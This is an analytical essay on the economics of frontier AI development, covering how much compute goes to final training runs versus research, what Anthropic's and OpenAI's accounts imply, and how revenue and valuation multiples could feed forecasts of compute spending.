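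MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax published too little about it for a precise estimate of its training cost. Denain and Wu's median estimate is $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. The top of that interval is well above the $32 million implied for all of MiniMax's final runs combined. They defend the median by pointing out that Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue and that companies tend to spend more on training their commercially important models.

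When Denain and Wu removed the Hailuo models from the final runs, MiniMax's share fell to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This overcorrects, because the development total still includes the research behind Hailuo. If Hailuo's share of development compute matched its share of revenue, the figure for MiniMax's other models would be about 18%.

These are all shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during research, while engineers fix bugs or wait between experiments, so final runs account for a larger share of calculations than of spending. Suppose final runs account for 10% of spending and use their chips at 30% utilization, while everything else runs at 15%. The final runs then perform about 18% of the calculations. A forecaster estimating the number of calculations in the largest training run should make this adjustment or start from that run's own cost and utilization.

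### Do followers experiment less?

A company behind the leaders should, in theory, need fewer experiments. It can read published research, train on the output of better models, or learn from a rival's product that something is possible. Its final training runs would take a larger share of its development compute, and it could match an older frontier model for much less than the original cost to develop.

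MiniMax's 22.6% fits this idea. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on them, a practice called distillation. But Z.ai is also a follower, and its share is close to OpenAI's. The safety company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which could be a sign of distillation. Denain and Wu give this little weight, because GLM-5 could have learned to do this from AI-written text on the web.

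The case for the theory therefore depends on MiniMax, and most of the gap between MiniMax and OpenAI disappears when Hailuo is excluded. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, and it doesn't justify using a higher final-run share for followers in a forecast.

Followers' compute bills may also leave out some of what they spend on developing models. According to the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue so far in 2026 came from companies using its products in violation of its policies. OnlyCFO thinks this was mostly distillation. At the low end, 5% of Anthropic's first-half revenue would be about $800 million. Anthropic would record the compute behind those sales as a cost of serving customers, although the buyers were using it to develop their own models.

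### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's prospectus gives much newer figures, but it doesn't list training separately. To estimate training spending, Tom's Hardware took the total compute bill and subtracted the cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. It then subtracted the most that Anthropic could have spent on free access to Claude. The remainder covers training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

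| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Development and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Development and internal use as a share of compute, at least | 52% | 66% |
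| Development and internal use as a share of revenue, at least | 103% | 36% |

In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute, and development and internal use took at least 66%. The 27% is a maximum because it is based on cost of revenue, which can include non-compute expenses such as payment processing. Any such expenses would make the true share for serving lower and the remainder higher.

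Free access probably cost Anthropic less than the upper limit. Sales, marketing and partnerships cost $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, and fees to partners had risen by $2.7 billion in a year, according to Hindustan Times. That leaves about $500 million for everything else in the category, including advertising, sales staff and any compute for free users. If free access had cost nothing, development and internal use would have taken 73% of compute. That share therefore doesn't change much between the two extremes, unless cost of revenue includes a lot besides compute.

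Counting free users as customers would raise the maximum share for serving from 27% to 34%. Anthropic earns nothing from them directly, but their requests use chips just as paying users' requests do.

On a comparable basis, Anthropic probably used a smaller share of its compute to serve customers than OpenAI did in 2024, even though their figures are close, at 27% and 26%. Anthropic's figure includes the compute used when cloud companies such as Amazon sell access to Claude, because Anthropic pays for it. OpenAI didn't pay for the compute behind Microsoft's sales of its models, so its figure leaves that compute out. If sales through cloud companies made up 48% of Anthropic's serving costs, the same as their share of its revenue, excluding them would reduce serving to about 16% of the remaining compute.

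Since Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, it was presumably giving up some sales to keep so much compute for research.

### One set of chips for several jobs

The split is also uncertain because the same chips can alternate between training and serving customers. In October 2025, most of the Amazon chips in Project Rainier, a group of data centers built for Anthropic, were serving customers. Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when customers needed the capacity, according to *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025).

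Suppose Anthropic rents a chip for $2 an hour and uses it to serve customers for 16 hours a day and to train models for the other eight. Splitting the $48 daily cost by hours puts training's share at $16. But if Anthropic needs the chip for its busiest hours of customer use and would rent it anyway, the training adds nothing to the bill. Both ways of counting are defensible. Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool, so its accounts can't show how much more it would have to pay to train a larger model.

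The split of spending can also differ from the split of computing power because prices vary. Short-term compute made up about half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026. If it cost twice as much per unit as capacity under long contracts, it provided only about a third of the computing power.

The split of spending between training and serving can therefore differ from the split of computing power. If Anthropic counts the expensive capacity as a cost of serving the customers who made it necessary, serving takes a larger share of spending than of computing power. If it charges every activity an average price, the shares match. Anthropic expects its dedicated infrastructure to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The split of spending could then shift even if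 every chip kept doing the same work.

### Final runs as a share of revenue

Multiplying the ratios gives a rough estimate of what final training runs cost relative to revenue:

| Company and period | Compute ÷ revenue | Development share of compute | Final-run share of development | Final runs ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 2 | 74% | 9.6% | about 14% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 2.0 | at least 52% | 10–23%, borrowed | about 10–23% |
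| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 0.55 | at least 66% | 10–23%, borrowed | about 3.5–8% |

Anthropic's development compute came to at least 36% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If final training runs took 10% to 23% of that compute spending, they cost about 3.5% to 8% of revenue, or roughly $600 million to $1.3 billion over six months. This is plausible, since it would pay for about one run of the near-billion-dollar size that Amodei predicted in 2024.

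Anthropic's development compute fell from about 103% of revenue to 36% in a year because revenue rose 14-fold while spending on development compute rose fivefold. Applying the 2025 percentage to 2026 revenue would have given a forecast of $16.8 billion of development compute for the half-year, nearly three times the $5.93 billion estimate.

The last step of the calculation is the weakest, because Anthropic hasn't published anything about the share of development compute that goes to final runs. The 10% to 23% range comes from OpenAI in 2024 and two much smaller Chinese companies in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic is more like OpenAI than MiniMax, since it has to find out for itself what works. That would favor the low end of the range, around 3.5% of revenue. The amount of internal use included in Anthropic's figure also suggests a lower share. But the 36% for development is a minimum, and a higher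 figure would raise the result.

The final-run share also depends on timing. Denain and Wu compared final runs with development spending one quarter before the models came out. If a company's development spending grows fivefold a year, it rises about 50% each quarter, so moving the comparison by one quarter would change the final-run share by about a third to a half.

### Why training is getting harder to separate

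The older estimates date from when most of the compute in a final run went into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then developers found ways to use much more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

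Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. A developer could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training spending at $2 million, and end up with an equally good model. The final run would cost about 89% less. But testing the new methods also took a lot of compute, which is probably why OpenAI's development spending kept rising even though GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. If OpenAI's final runs had cost $480 million in 2025, the same as in the 2024 estimate, they would have been only about 5% of its projected spending on development compute.

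Epoch AI expected this dip to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers were able to increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, $2 million becomes $2 billion within a year, so post-training would soon stop being a cheap addition to pre-training. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. If the share of the compute budget that went to final training runs in 2024 is applied to later models, it could be too high for one generation and too low for the next.

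Reinforcement learning also makes the cost of a run harder to calculate, because an estimate based on operations alone misses much of what reinforcement learning costs. The model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, which is the same kind of work as answering customers and uses the chips less efficiently than pre-training does. If a run performs 10²⁵ operations of pre-training at 25% utilization and 10²⁴ operations of reinforcement learning at 5%, reinforcement learning makes up 9% of the operations but a third of the cost. At 3% utilization, which is near the middle of the range in Denain and Wu's appendix, it makes up 45% of the cost.

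It also isn't always clear which compute counts toward a model's training. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger one. Denain and Wu avoid part of this problem by counting a base model's training only once when a company releases several versions of it.

Frequent releases make such choices more important. According to OnlyCFO, over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from model versions released in the previous six months. If many of these were updates of existing models, a cost estimate for each version depends on how much of the earlier training it includes. The short life of each version also makes development look more like a running cost than a one-time investment. OnlyCFO calculates that counting half of Anthropic's research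 and development expenses as a cost of revenue would reduce its gross margin for the first half of 2026 from 85% to about 55%. OnlyCFO acknowledges that the choice of half is arbitrary.

Anthropic's own use of Claude is the part of the remainder that outsiders know least about. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's method puts all internal use in the remainder, whether Claude is writing training code, running an experiment or drafting a contract for the sales team. The first two uses help develop models, although the compute does the same kind of work as it does when serving a customer. The contract has nothing to do with training. If a fifth of the $5.93 billion went on uses unrelated to developing models, development compute would fall to $4.7 billion, or 29% of revenue.

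The research part of this internal use may grow quickly. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that it could soon meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Research agents need compute to run and to carry out the experiments they design. A company could therefore greatly increase its development compute without enlarging its final training runs.

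## How much of its revenue would it make sense for a company to put into training?

A company that wants to maximize profit should keep adding to its training budget until another dollar of training adds no more than a dollar to future profit, with later profits discounted because investors prefer to have money sooner. Current revenue isn't part of this rule, but it helps the company estimate what a better model could earn, and it supplies part of the cash for training.

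Suppose every doubling of the training budget lets a developer sell $3 billion more over a model's life, and serving customers takes 30% of sales. Each doubling then adds $2.1 billion of gross profit, which is revenue minus serving costs. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion is clearly worthwhile. Going from $2 billion to $4 billion costs almost as much as it brings in, and going from $4 billion to $8 billion loses $1.9 billion. The exact stopping point is about $3 billion:

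**best training budget = gross margin × extra revenue per doubling ÷ ln 2**

The best budget would be half as large if the gross margin were 35% instead of 70%. It would also halve if a rival's model made this one obsolete in half the time, because each doubling would then bring in about half the sales. A one-year delay in profit matters less. If investors want a 15% return, the delay lowers the best budget from $3.0 billion to $2.6 billion.

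Progress by rivals can be a reason to spend less on training or more. It favors spending less because each model has less time to earn back its cost. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had arguably overtaken the base GPT-5 model within three months of GPT-5's release, according to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). But it also favors spending more, because a company that skips a generation loses customers, so more sales depend on each improvement.

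Nobody has published a good estimate of the extra revenue per doubling, so the rule can't yet produce a reliable percentage. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2026), Amodei used the same reasoning to argue for a rough range. He imagined a developer that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on training. Raising training's share to 70% would cost another $20 billion and make the model only 1.4 times as big. He thought the money might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. He concluded that training should take a substantial fraction of the business, neither 5% nor 95%.

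The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a company expecting fast progress should put more than half into training and give up the profit. Amodei replied that he meant diminishing returns beyond $50 billion a year, and Patel answered that even diminishing returns on "a genius" could be high. They disagree about how much revenue more training would bring in at a scale no company has reached.

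Amodei and Patel also disagreed about margins. Amodei expects three or four AI developers to survive, as in cloud computing, because entry costs so much. He argued that with so few competitors, prices stay above cost. Patel pointed out that a developer can earn a good margin only while its model is better than the alternatives, so it can never stop paying for improvements.

### Spending ahead of revenue

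A model earns most of its revenue after the company has paid to train it. A growing company that sets its budget by next year's sales will therefore seem to overspend this year:

**training ÷ this year's revenue = (training ÷ next year's revenue) × revenue growth**

A training budget of 30% of next year's revenue equals 45% of this year's revenue if revenue grows by half, 90% if it triples, and 300% if it grows tenfold.

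The difference is large in the companies' own figures. Sevilla and colleagues put OpenAI's 2025 spending on development compute at $8.3 billion. They also put its 2024 revenue at $4 billion, while its run rates suggest $3.5 billion.

| Company and period | Development compute | Share of revenue in the same period | Share of revenue a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about 125% | 38% |
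| OpenAI, 2025 | $8.3 billion | 63% | 23–25%, expected |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.2 billion | at least 103% | at least 7% |

OpenAI's spending looks much less extravagant compared with the following year's revenue. Anthropic probably didn't choose to spend as little as 7%, since a company can plan only for the revenue it expects. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold every year, but that its plans always assumed growth would slow.

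### Ordering capacity ahead of demand

The second lag is the 12 to 18 months between ordering compute and using it, which helped to push Anthropic's ratio down in 2026. Its effect depends on the revenue forecast:

**actual ratio = planned ratio × forecast revenue ÷ actual revenue**

Suppose a company plans to spend as much on compute as it expects to earn. If its revenue turns out to be twice the forecast, its ratio of compute spending to revenue is 0.5 instead of 1.0. If revenue is half the forecast, the ratio is 2.0. The lag between planning the spending and earning the revenue changes the ratio only when the forecast is wrong, unlike the wait for a model to pay off.

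In late 2025, Anthropic was projecting revenue of $15.2 billion for 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025), but it earned more than that in the first six months of the year. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion and its compute spending about $29 billion, or 0.57 of revenue.

The same $29 billion would have been 1.9 times the forecast revenue, but it includes compute that Anthropic bought at short notice. Leaving out $5 billion of that compute in each of the last two quarters lowers the ratio to about 1.2. This is a rough guess at the ratio Anthropic had planned, since it placed many of the orders before making this forecast. It suggests that the company expected a moderate fall from 1.6 in 2025, and that unexpected revenue caused most of the actual drop.

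Amodei argues that these errors also determine which years are profitable. In his simplified example, a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute and expects to use half of it for customers, which would bring in $150 billion. The remaining compute goes to training. The middle row of this table is his example, and the other two apply the same figures to different levels of demand:

| Demand | Serving compute | Training compute | Revenue | Profit before other costs | Training ÷ revenue |
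|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the forecast | $25 billion | $75 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion | 100% |
| As forecast | $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion | 33% |
| 50% above the forecast | $75 billion | $25 billion | $225 billion | $125 billion | 11% |

The share of revenue spent on training ranges from 11% to 100% over these years, even though the company never changes its strategy. A forecaster who saw only one year could easily mistake that year's share for a fixed policy.

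Anthropic's accounts only partly fit this example. Unexpected demand brought an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. But it didn't leave a smaller share of compute for research, since the share going to development and internal use rose from at least 52% to at least 66% over the year. Amodei's example assumes that each dollar spent on serving compute brings in $3. At Anthropic, each dollar of serving costs brought in $1.14 in the first half of 2025 and $6.84 a year later, so the company could earn far more without taking many chips away from research.

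### Ordering too much or too little

Overestimating future revenue is more dangerous than underestimating it, because a company that buys too much compute can go bankrupt. Amodei illustrated this risk with Anthropic's revenue run rate, which was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. Continued tenfold annual growth would have taken it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute a year in anticipation, he said, even revenue of $800 billion wouldn't prevent bankruptcy. He therefore accepted the risk of turning customers away and ordered less compute than tenfold growth would require.

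OpenAI argued the opposite in a memo to its investors, which Kim (2026) describes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, compared with 1.9 for its own, and predicted the gap would widen. It argued that a shortage of compute limits what a company can offer its customers. Kim agreed, pointing out that Claude often stopped working when demand was high.

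The later accounts suggest that Anthropic could afford the shortage. If its $5 billion of short-term compute cost 50% to 100% more than capacity under long contracts, the extra cost was between $1.7 billion and $2.5 billion, or 10% to 15% of the quarter's revenue. The company's adjusted operating margin fell from about 19% to 15%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). These figures exclude the sales Anthropic lost for lack of chips, and those lost sales may have cost it more.

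Anthropic has since signed much larger compute deals. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest will together cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. To keep that cost to 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $178 billion a year.

### Should training and serving cost about the same?

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* addresses the narrower question of how a developer should divide a given amount of compute. It starts from the coincidence that a year of serving OpenAI's customers took about as much compute as training one model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company's models generated about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers at the time trained models on about 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token takes about three times as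 much compute in training as in serving, so training a model took about as much compute as serving 30 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI's explanation is that a developer can often get the same performance by using more compute to train a model and less to run it, or the reverse. For example, it can train a small model on extra data so that each answer takes less compute. Or it can have an existing model try a problem several times and keep the best attempt. As a rule of thumb, such techniques let a developer cut one kind of compute tenfold by increasing the other about tenfold.

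Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for serving. If it trains with 10 units instead, it can serve the same customers equally well with 10, and its total falls from 101 to 20. Using more compute for training keeps lowering the total until the two amounts are equal, as they are here.

The general result allows for uneven trades. Let *T* be training compute and *I* serving compute, and suppose that cutting training by a factor of 10^*β* requires raising serving by a factor of 10^*α*. The developer can then choose any *t* in the following expression without changing performance:

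**total compute = 10^(−*βt*) × *T* + 10^(*αt*) × *I***

If *T* and *I* are already the cheapest combination, the total is lowest when *t* is zero. Its slope there is therefore zero, so *αI* = *βT*. Training should then get a share of *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*), and serving should get the rest.

If a tenfold increase in training compute cuts serving compute a hundredfold, then *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, and training should get two-thirds of the compute. For one side to need ten times as much compute as the other, a tenfold increase on that side would have to save ten orders of magnitude on the other, and Epoch AI found no evidence of such a lopsided trade-off. The trade-off only needs to hold near the split that the developer has chosen, not at every scale.

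A later analysis by Epoch AI treats a model's output as proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*, where *c* is *α* ÷ *β* and probably close to 1. If *c* is 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output. The best split between the two stays the same at any budget, which gives forecasters some reason to hold it constant as a company grows. The tradeoff can't hold indefinitely, however, because at some point more training no longer improves performance on a given task.

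The recorded splits are all fairly close to parity:

| Company and period | Development compute | Serving compute, including free users | Development ÷ serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about $2 billion | 2.5 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8.3 billion | $8.8 billion | 0.9 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.20 billion | at most $1.14 billion | at least 1.1 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | at most $3.02 billion | at least 2.0 |

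This is weak support for the theory, because the theory predicts only that a company won't spend ten times as much on training as on serving, or the reverse. The theory is also about training the model that customers use, while development compute covers much more than that. If only final training runs are counted, OpenAI's ratio of training to serving spending for 2024 would be about 0.24. That also fits the prediction, even though spending on serving would be about four times spending on training.

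Epoch AI's model also simplifies by assuming that developers know future demand exactly and can move compute freely between training and serving customers. It doesn't account for compute for serving customers next year probably being cheaper than compute for training today.

At parity, the share of revenue a company spends on training depends on how much it spends on serving, since the two are equal. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, that would be about 15% of revenue, or 19% counting free users. Its actual development and internal use took at least 36%, probably because Epoch AI's calculation finds the cheapest way to reach a given performance, while a company that competes for customers also trains to improve performance. A high margin makes each customer it wins more valuable.

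### Does each model pay for itself?

Amodei argued in 2025 on John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, that AI companies can lose money every year even when each of their models is a good investment. Amodei's starting example, which Dubach quotes in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, is a model that costs $100 million to train in 2023 and brings in $200 million in 2024.

In the 2026 interview he used larger invented numbers. A company spends $1 billion training a model in one year. The next year, the model earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, so it makes a $2 billion profit over its life. During that second year the company also spends $10 billion training the model's successor, so it reports revenue of $4 billion, costs of $11 billion and a loss of $7 billion for the year.

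The training budget in this example is 250% of current revenue. If the successor brings in as much revenue relative to its training cost as its predecessor did, it will bring in $40 billion, and the budget will be 25% of the following year's revenue. But if revenue only triples, to $12 billion, the successor's gross profit will be $9 billion, less than the $10 billion it cost to train. Revenue has to grow at least 3.3-fold for a tenfold increase in training spending to break even.

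Amodei expects training budgets to level off eventually, since compute can't keep tripling every year in an economy that grows by 10% to 20% even with powerful AI. Dubach doubts that companies can stop, because cheaper open-source models would then catch up and customers would switch to them.

### What GPT-5 earned

Sevilla and colleagues tested the claim with OpenAI's finances. They couldn't separate one model's revenue from another's, so they counted everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. These are their estimates, as revised in March 2026:

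| OpenAI during GPT-5's four months | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Serving compute, including free users | $4 billion |
| Staff, excluding research | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |

After paying for serving compute, OpenAI had about $2 billion of its revenue left, a gross margin of about 30%. It roughly broke even after its other costs, before counting the 20% or so of revenue it owed Microsoft under their agreement. With that included, it probably lost money.

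The compute estimate comes from OpenAI's reported 33% margin on serving compute for all of 2025, with costs assigned in proportion to revenue. The staff figure is less certain. Most of it is share awards, and Sevilla and colleagues assumed that 40% of these went to people who run and sell the models rather than develop them. They varied such assumptions and got 90% ranges of 25% to 45% for the gross margin and −30% to 10% for the operating margin before research and Microsoft's share.

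None of this includes the cost of developing GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including staff and data. It spent about $5 billion of that between the release of its o3 model in April and the release of GPT-5. The gross profit of $2 billion covered less than half of that $5 billion. To recover all of it in four months, OpenAI would have needed a gross margin of about 83%.

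Whether gross profit covered the cost of GPT-5 depends on which costs are counted. Counting only development compute in those four months would lower the cost to about $2.9 billion, still more than the gross profit. But the final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which probably cost about $390 million, so gross profit would have covered that run alone several times over. Amodei doesn't say whether the $1 billion "cost to train" in his example includes failed experiments and researchers' pay.

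How long the models are sold also matters. Sevilla and colleagues extended the calculation to GPT-5.2, whose first three months added about $2 billion of gross profit. That brought the models' total to about $4 billion, against development costs of more than $7 billion, and three more months might have been enough to break even. Some of the research will also help OpenAI build later models.

Anthropic's more recent accounts are much closer to Amodei's description. Its gross profit in the first half of 2026 was $13.9 billion, nearly twice its total spending on compute in 2025. Its gross margin of 85% was slightly above the level GPT-5 would have needed. So models can earn back their development costs quickly, but only with higher margins than OpenAI had in 2025.

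### Research spending in other industries

OnlyCFO's figures imply that total research and development spending, including staff, equaled about 60% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. At OpenAI, it equaled about 115% of revenue in 2025.

Established software companies can't spend that much without losing money. Sevilla and colleagues report that software businesses typically have gross margins of 60% to 80%, and that Adobe, Intuit, Salesforce and ServiceNow spend 27% to 35% of revenue on sales and marketing. A company within those ranges has 25% to 53% of revenue left for research, administration and profit combined.

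Software companies can also sell what they build for several years, as OnlyCFO points out, while most of Anthropic's revenue comes from model versions less than six months old. Suppose a product costs $1 billion to develop and brings in $2 billion a year. If it sells for six months, its development cost equals 100% of its revenue. If it sells for two years, the share is 25%, and if it sells for ten years, 5%.

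AI chips are closer to the two-year case, since they lose about half their value in a little over two years at the rate Cottier and colleagues assumed. A successful drug can sell for much longer because a patent keeps copies off the market. AI models have relatively short useful lives, although this comparison exaggerates the difference when a new version reuses much of the old one's training.

Growth accounts for much of the remaining gap. OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, which is 42% to 45% of its expected 2026 revenue and within the range a software company could afford.

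## Why would a forecast multiply revenue by a valuation factor?

A company's valuation tends to rise with its revenue, so a forecaster can assume that the money the company raises by selling shares also grows with revenue. Multiplying revenue by a valuation factor is a shortcut for adding that money to revenue.

### Deriving the factor

The money a company raises in a funding round is the dilution times the valuation, and the valuation is the valuation multiple times revenue. Dividing by revenue gives:

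**new equity ÷ revenue = dilution × valuation multiple**

A company valued at 20 times its revenue can raise a full year's revenue by selling 5% of itself.

Some of the new money goes to staff and other costs, and the company may take years to spend it. The forecaster also needs to know how much of its revenue the company would spend on compute without investors. That own-funds share is roughly compute's share of total costs, or about 50% to 60% at the companies with known accounts. Together these terms give:

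**compute spending = revenue × (own-funds share + dilution × multiple × compute share of new money ÷ years)**

The equation follows from the definitions and doesn't come from a published forecast. The part in brackets is the compute-to-revenue ratio. Dividing it by the own-funds share gives the valuation factor, the number by which a forecaster would multiply the budget that revenue alone could support:

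**valuation factor = 1 + (dilution × multiple × compute share of new money ÷ years) ÷ own-funds share**

The invented company from earlier has $10 billion of revenue, a valuation of $200 billion and $9 billion from new shares. If it spends half its revenue on compute, along with 60% of the new money over two years, it spends $5 billion a year from revenue and $2.7 billion a year from investors, so its valuation factor is 1.54. The factor would be 2.08 if it spent the new money in one year, and 1.27 if it took four. The factor therefore depends as much on the spending period as on the valuation multiple, although the press reports only the multiple.

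For a funding round that has already happened, new equity per dollar of revenue is the amount raised divided by revenue, so the valuation cancels out. The valuation matters only in a forecast, where someone has to guess the dilution and the valuation multiple separately.

### Two rounds of 2026

On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed a round with $122 billion "in committed capital" at a valuation of $852 billion. Its revenue was $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month* (2026). The valuation was therefore 35.5 times annual revenue, and investors committed about five years' revenue for 14.3% of the company.

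The Information stressed that these were commitments and not necessarily cash. SoftBank would pay its $30 billion in three installments by October, and Amazon would pay only $15 billion of its $50 billion at first. Amazon's other $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). OpenAI isn't planning to go public before 2027, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Without the conditional money, the round comes to $87 billion, or 3.6 years' revenue.

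To use the formula, a forecaster also has to know how fast OpenAI will spend the money. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) cites a Financial Times report on a private presentation, which projected that OpenAI would spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in from 2026 to 2030, an average of $56 billion a year. At this rate, the $87 billion would last about 19 months and the full $122 billion about 26 months.

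If half of OpenAI's spending goes to compute, as in 2025, money from investors would add about $28 billion a year to its compute budget. Half of its expected 2026 revenue would add another $16.5 billion to $18 billion. The total of about $45 billion is a little below the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Dividing that total by the part that comes from revenue gives a valuation factor of about 2.6.

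Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought in less money relative to revenue. The company raised $105.4 billion, of which $79.4 billion came from selling 956.4 million shares at $83 in the listing and $26 billion from selling shares privately at the same price. The $107.3 billion reported in headlines also includes shares sold by the seven co-founders, and Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* notes that the company receives nothing from those. The banks that arranged the listing earned a fee of $550 million, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, and had an option on more shares that could bring in another $12.2 billion.

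The listing price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four was $68 billion. Selling 7% of the company therefore raised just over one and a half years' revenue.

The $1.5 trillion valuation includes shares that employees could receive later through stock options and similar awards. Without them, the valuation was about $1.1 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Either figure works if the forecaster uses it throughout. The larger valuation gives a multiple of 22 and dilution of 7.0%, while the smaller gives 16 and 9.6%. Both pairs multiply to about 1.5 years' revenue. But multiplying the smaller multiple by the smaller dilution would give 1.1 years' revenue, and multiplying the larger multiple by the larger dilution would give 2.1.

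OpenAI's round raised 3.3 times as much as Anthropic's relative to revenue. OpenAI's valuation multiple was 1.6 times as high, and it sold twice as large a share of the company. The share existing owners were willing to give up therefore made more difference than the valuation multiple.

### How multiples have changed

The table compares valuations with annualized revenue, which is the company's latest run rate or a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12.

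| Round | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple | New money | Dilution | New money ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $157 billion | $3.6 billion | 44 | $6.6 billion | 4.2% | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $1.0–1.5 billion | 40–61 | $3.5 billion | 5.7% | 2.3–3.5 |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $300 billion | about $7.6 billion | about 39 | $40 billion | 13.3% | 5.3 |
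| Anthropic, September 2025 | $183 billion | $5 billion | 37 | $13 billion | 7.1% | 2.6 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 | $30 billion | 7.9% | 2.1 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $24 billion | 36 | $122 billion | 14.3% | 5.1 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 | $65 billion | 6.7% | 1.4 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 19 | $105 billion | 7.0% | 1.3 |

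Two of the revenue figures are uncertain. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic gets $13Bn in latest round, valuation triples to $183Bn* (2025) puts Anthropic's run rate in March 2025 at about $1 billion, which implies a multiple of 61. But Business Standard's *Anthropic valued at $183 billion after $13 billion fundraise led by ICONIQ* (2025) dates that run rate to the beginning of the year. Anthropic's first-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was $1.5 billion, which implies a multiple of 40. OpenAI's revenue for March 2025 is estimated by assuming steady growth from a run rate of $5.5 billion at the end of 2024 to $21 billion in January 2026.

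Anthropic (2026) announced its May 2026 round as $65 billion, but Peterson notes that large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of this.

Anthropic's multiple has fallen by at least half since early 2025, while OpenAI's has hardly changed since its March 2025 funding round. In early October 2026, OpenAI was negotiating to raise $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Peterson. Its revenue run rate was just over $40 billion in August, so the multiple would again be about 36.

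Accounting differences explain little of the gap between the two companies' multiples. Anthropic includes the cloud companies' fees in its revenue, but Peterson calculates that they made up only about 7.6% of the 2025 total. Subtracting the same percentage from its November 2026 revenue would raise its multiple from 19 to 20.

Multiples this high make sense only if investors expect rapid growth. In *Moat or Mirage?*, written for the investment firm Research Affiliates, Brightman (2026) converts multiples of sales into multiples of earnings. If a third of revenue eventually became profit after tax, which Brightman considers extremely generous, a company valued at 20 times its sales would cost 61 times its earnings, and one valued at 35 times its sales would cost 106 times its earnings.

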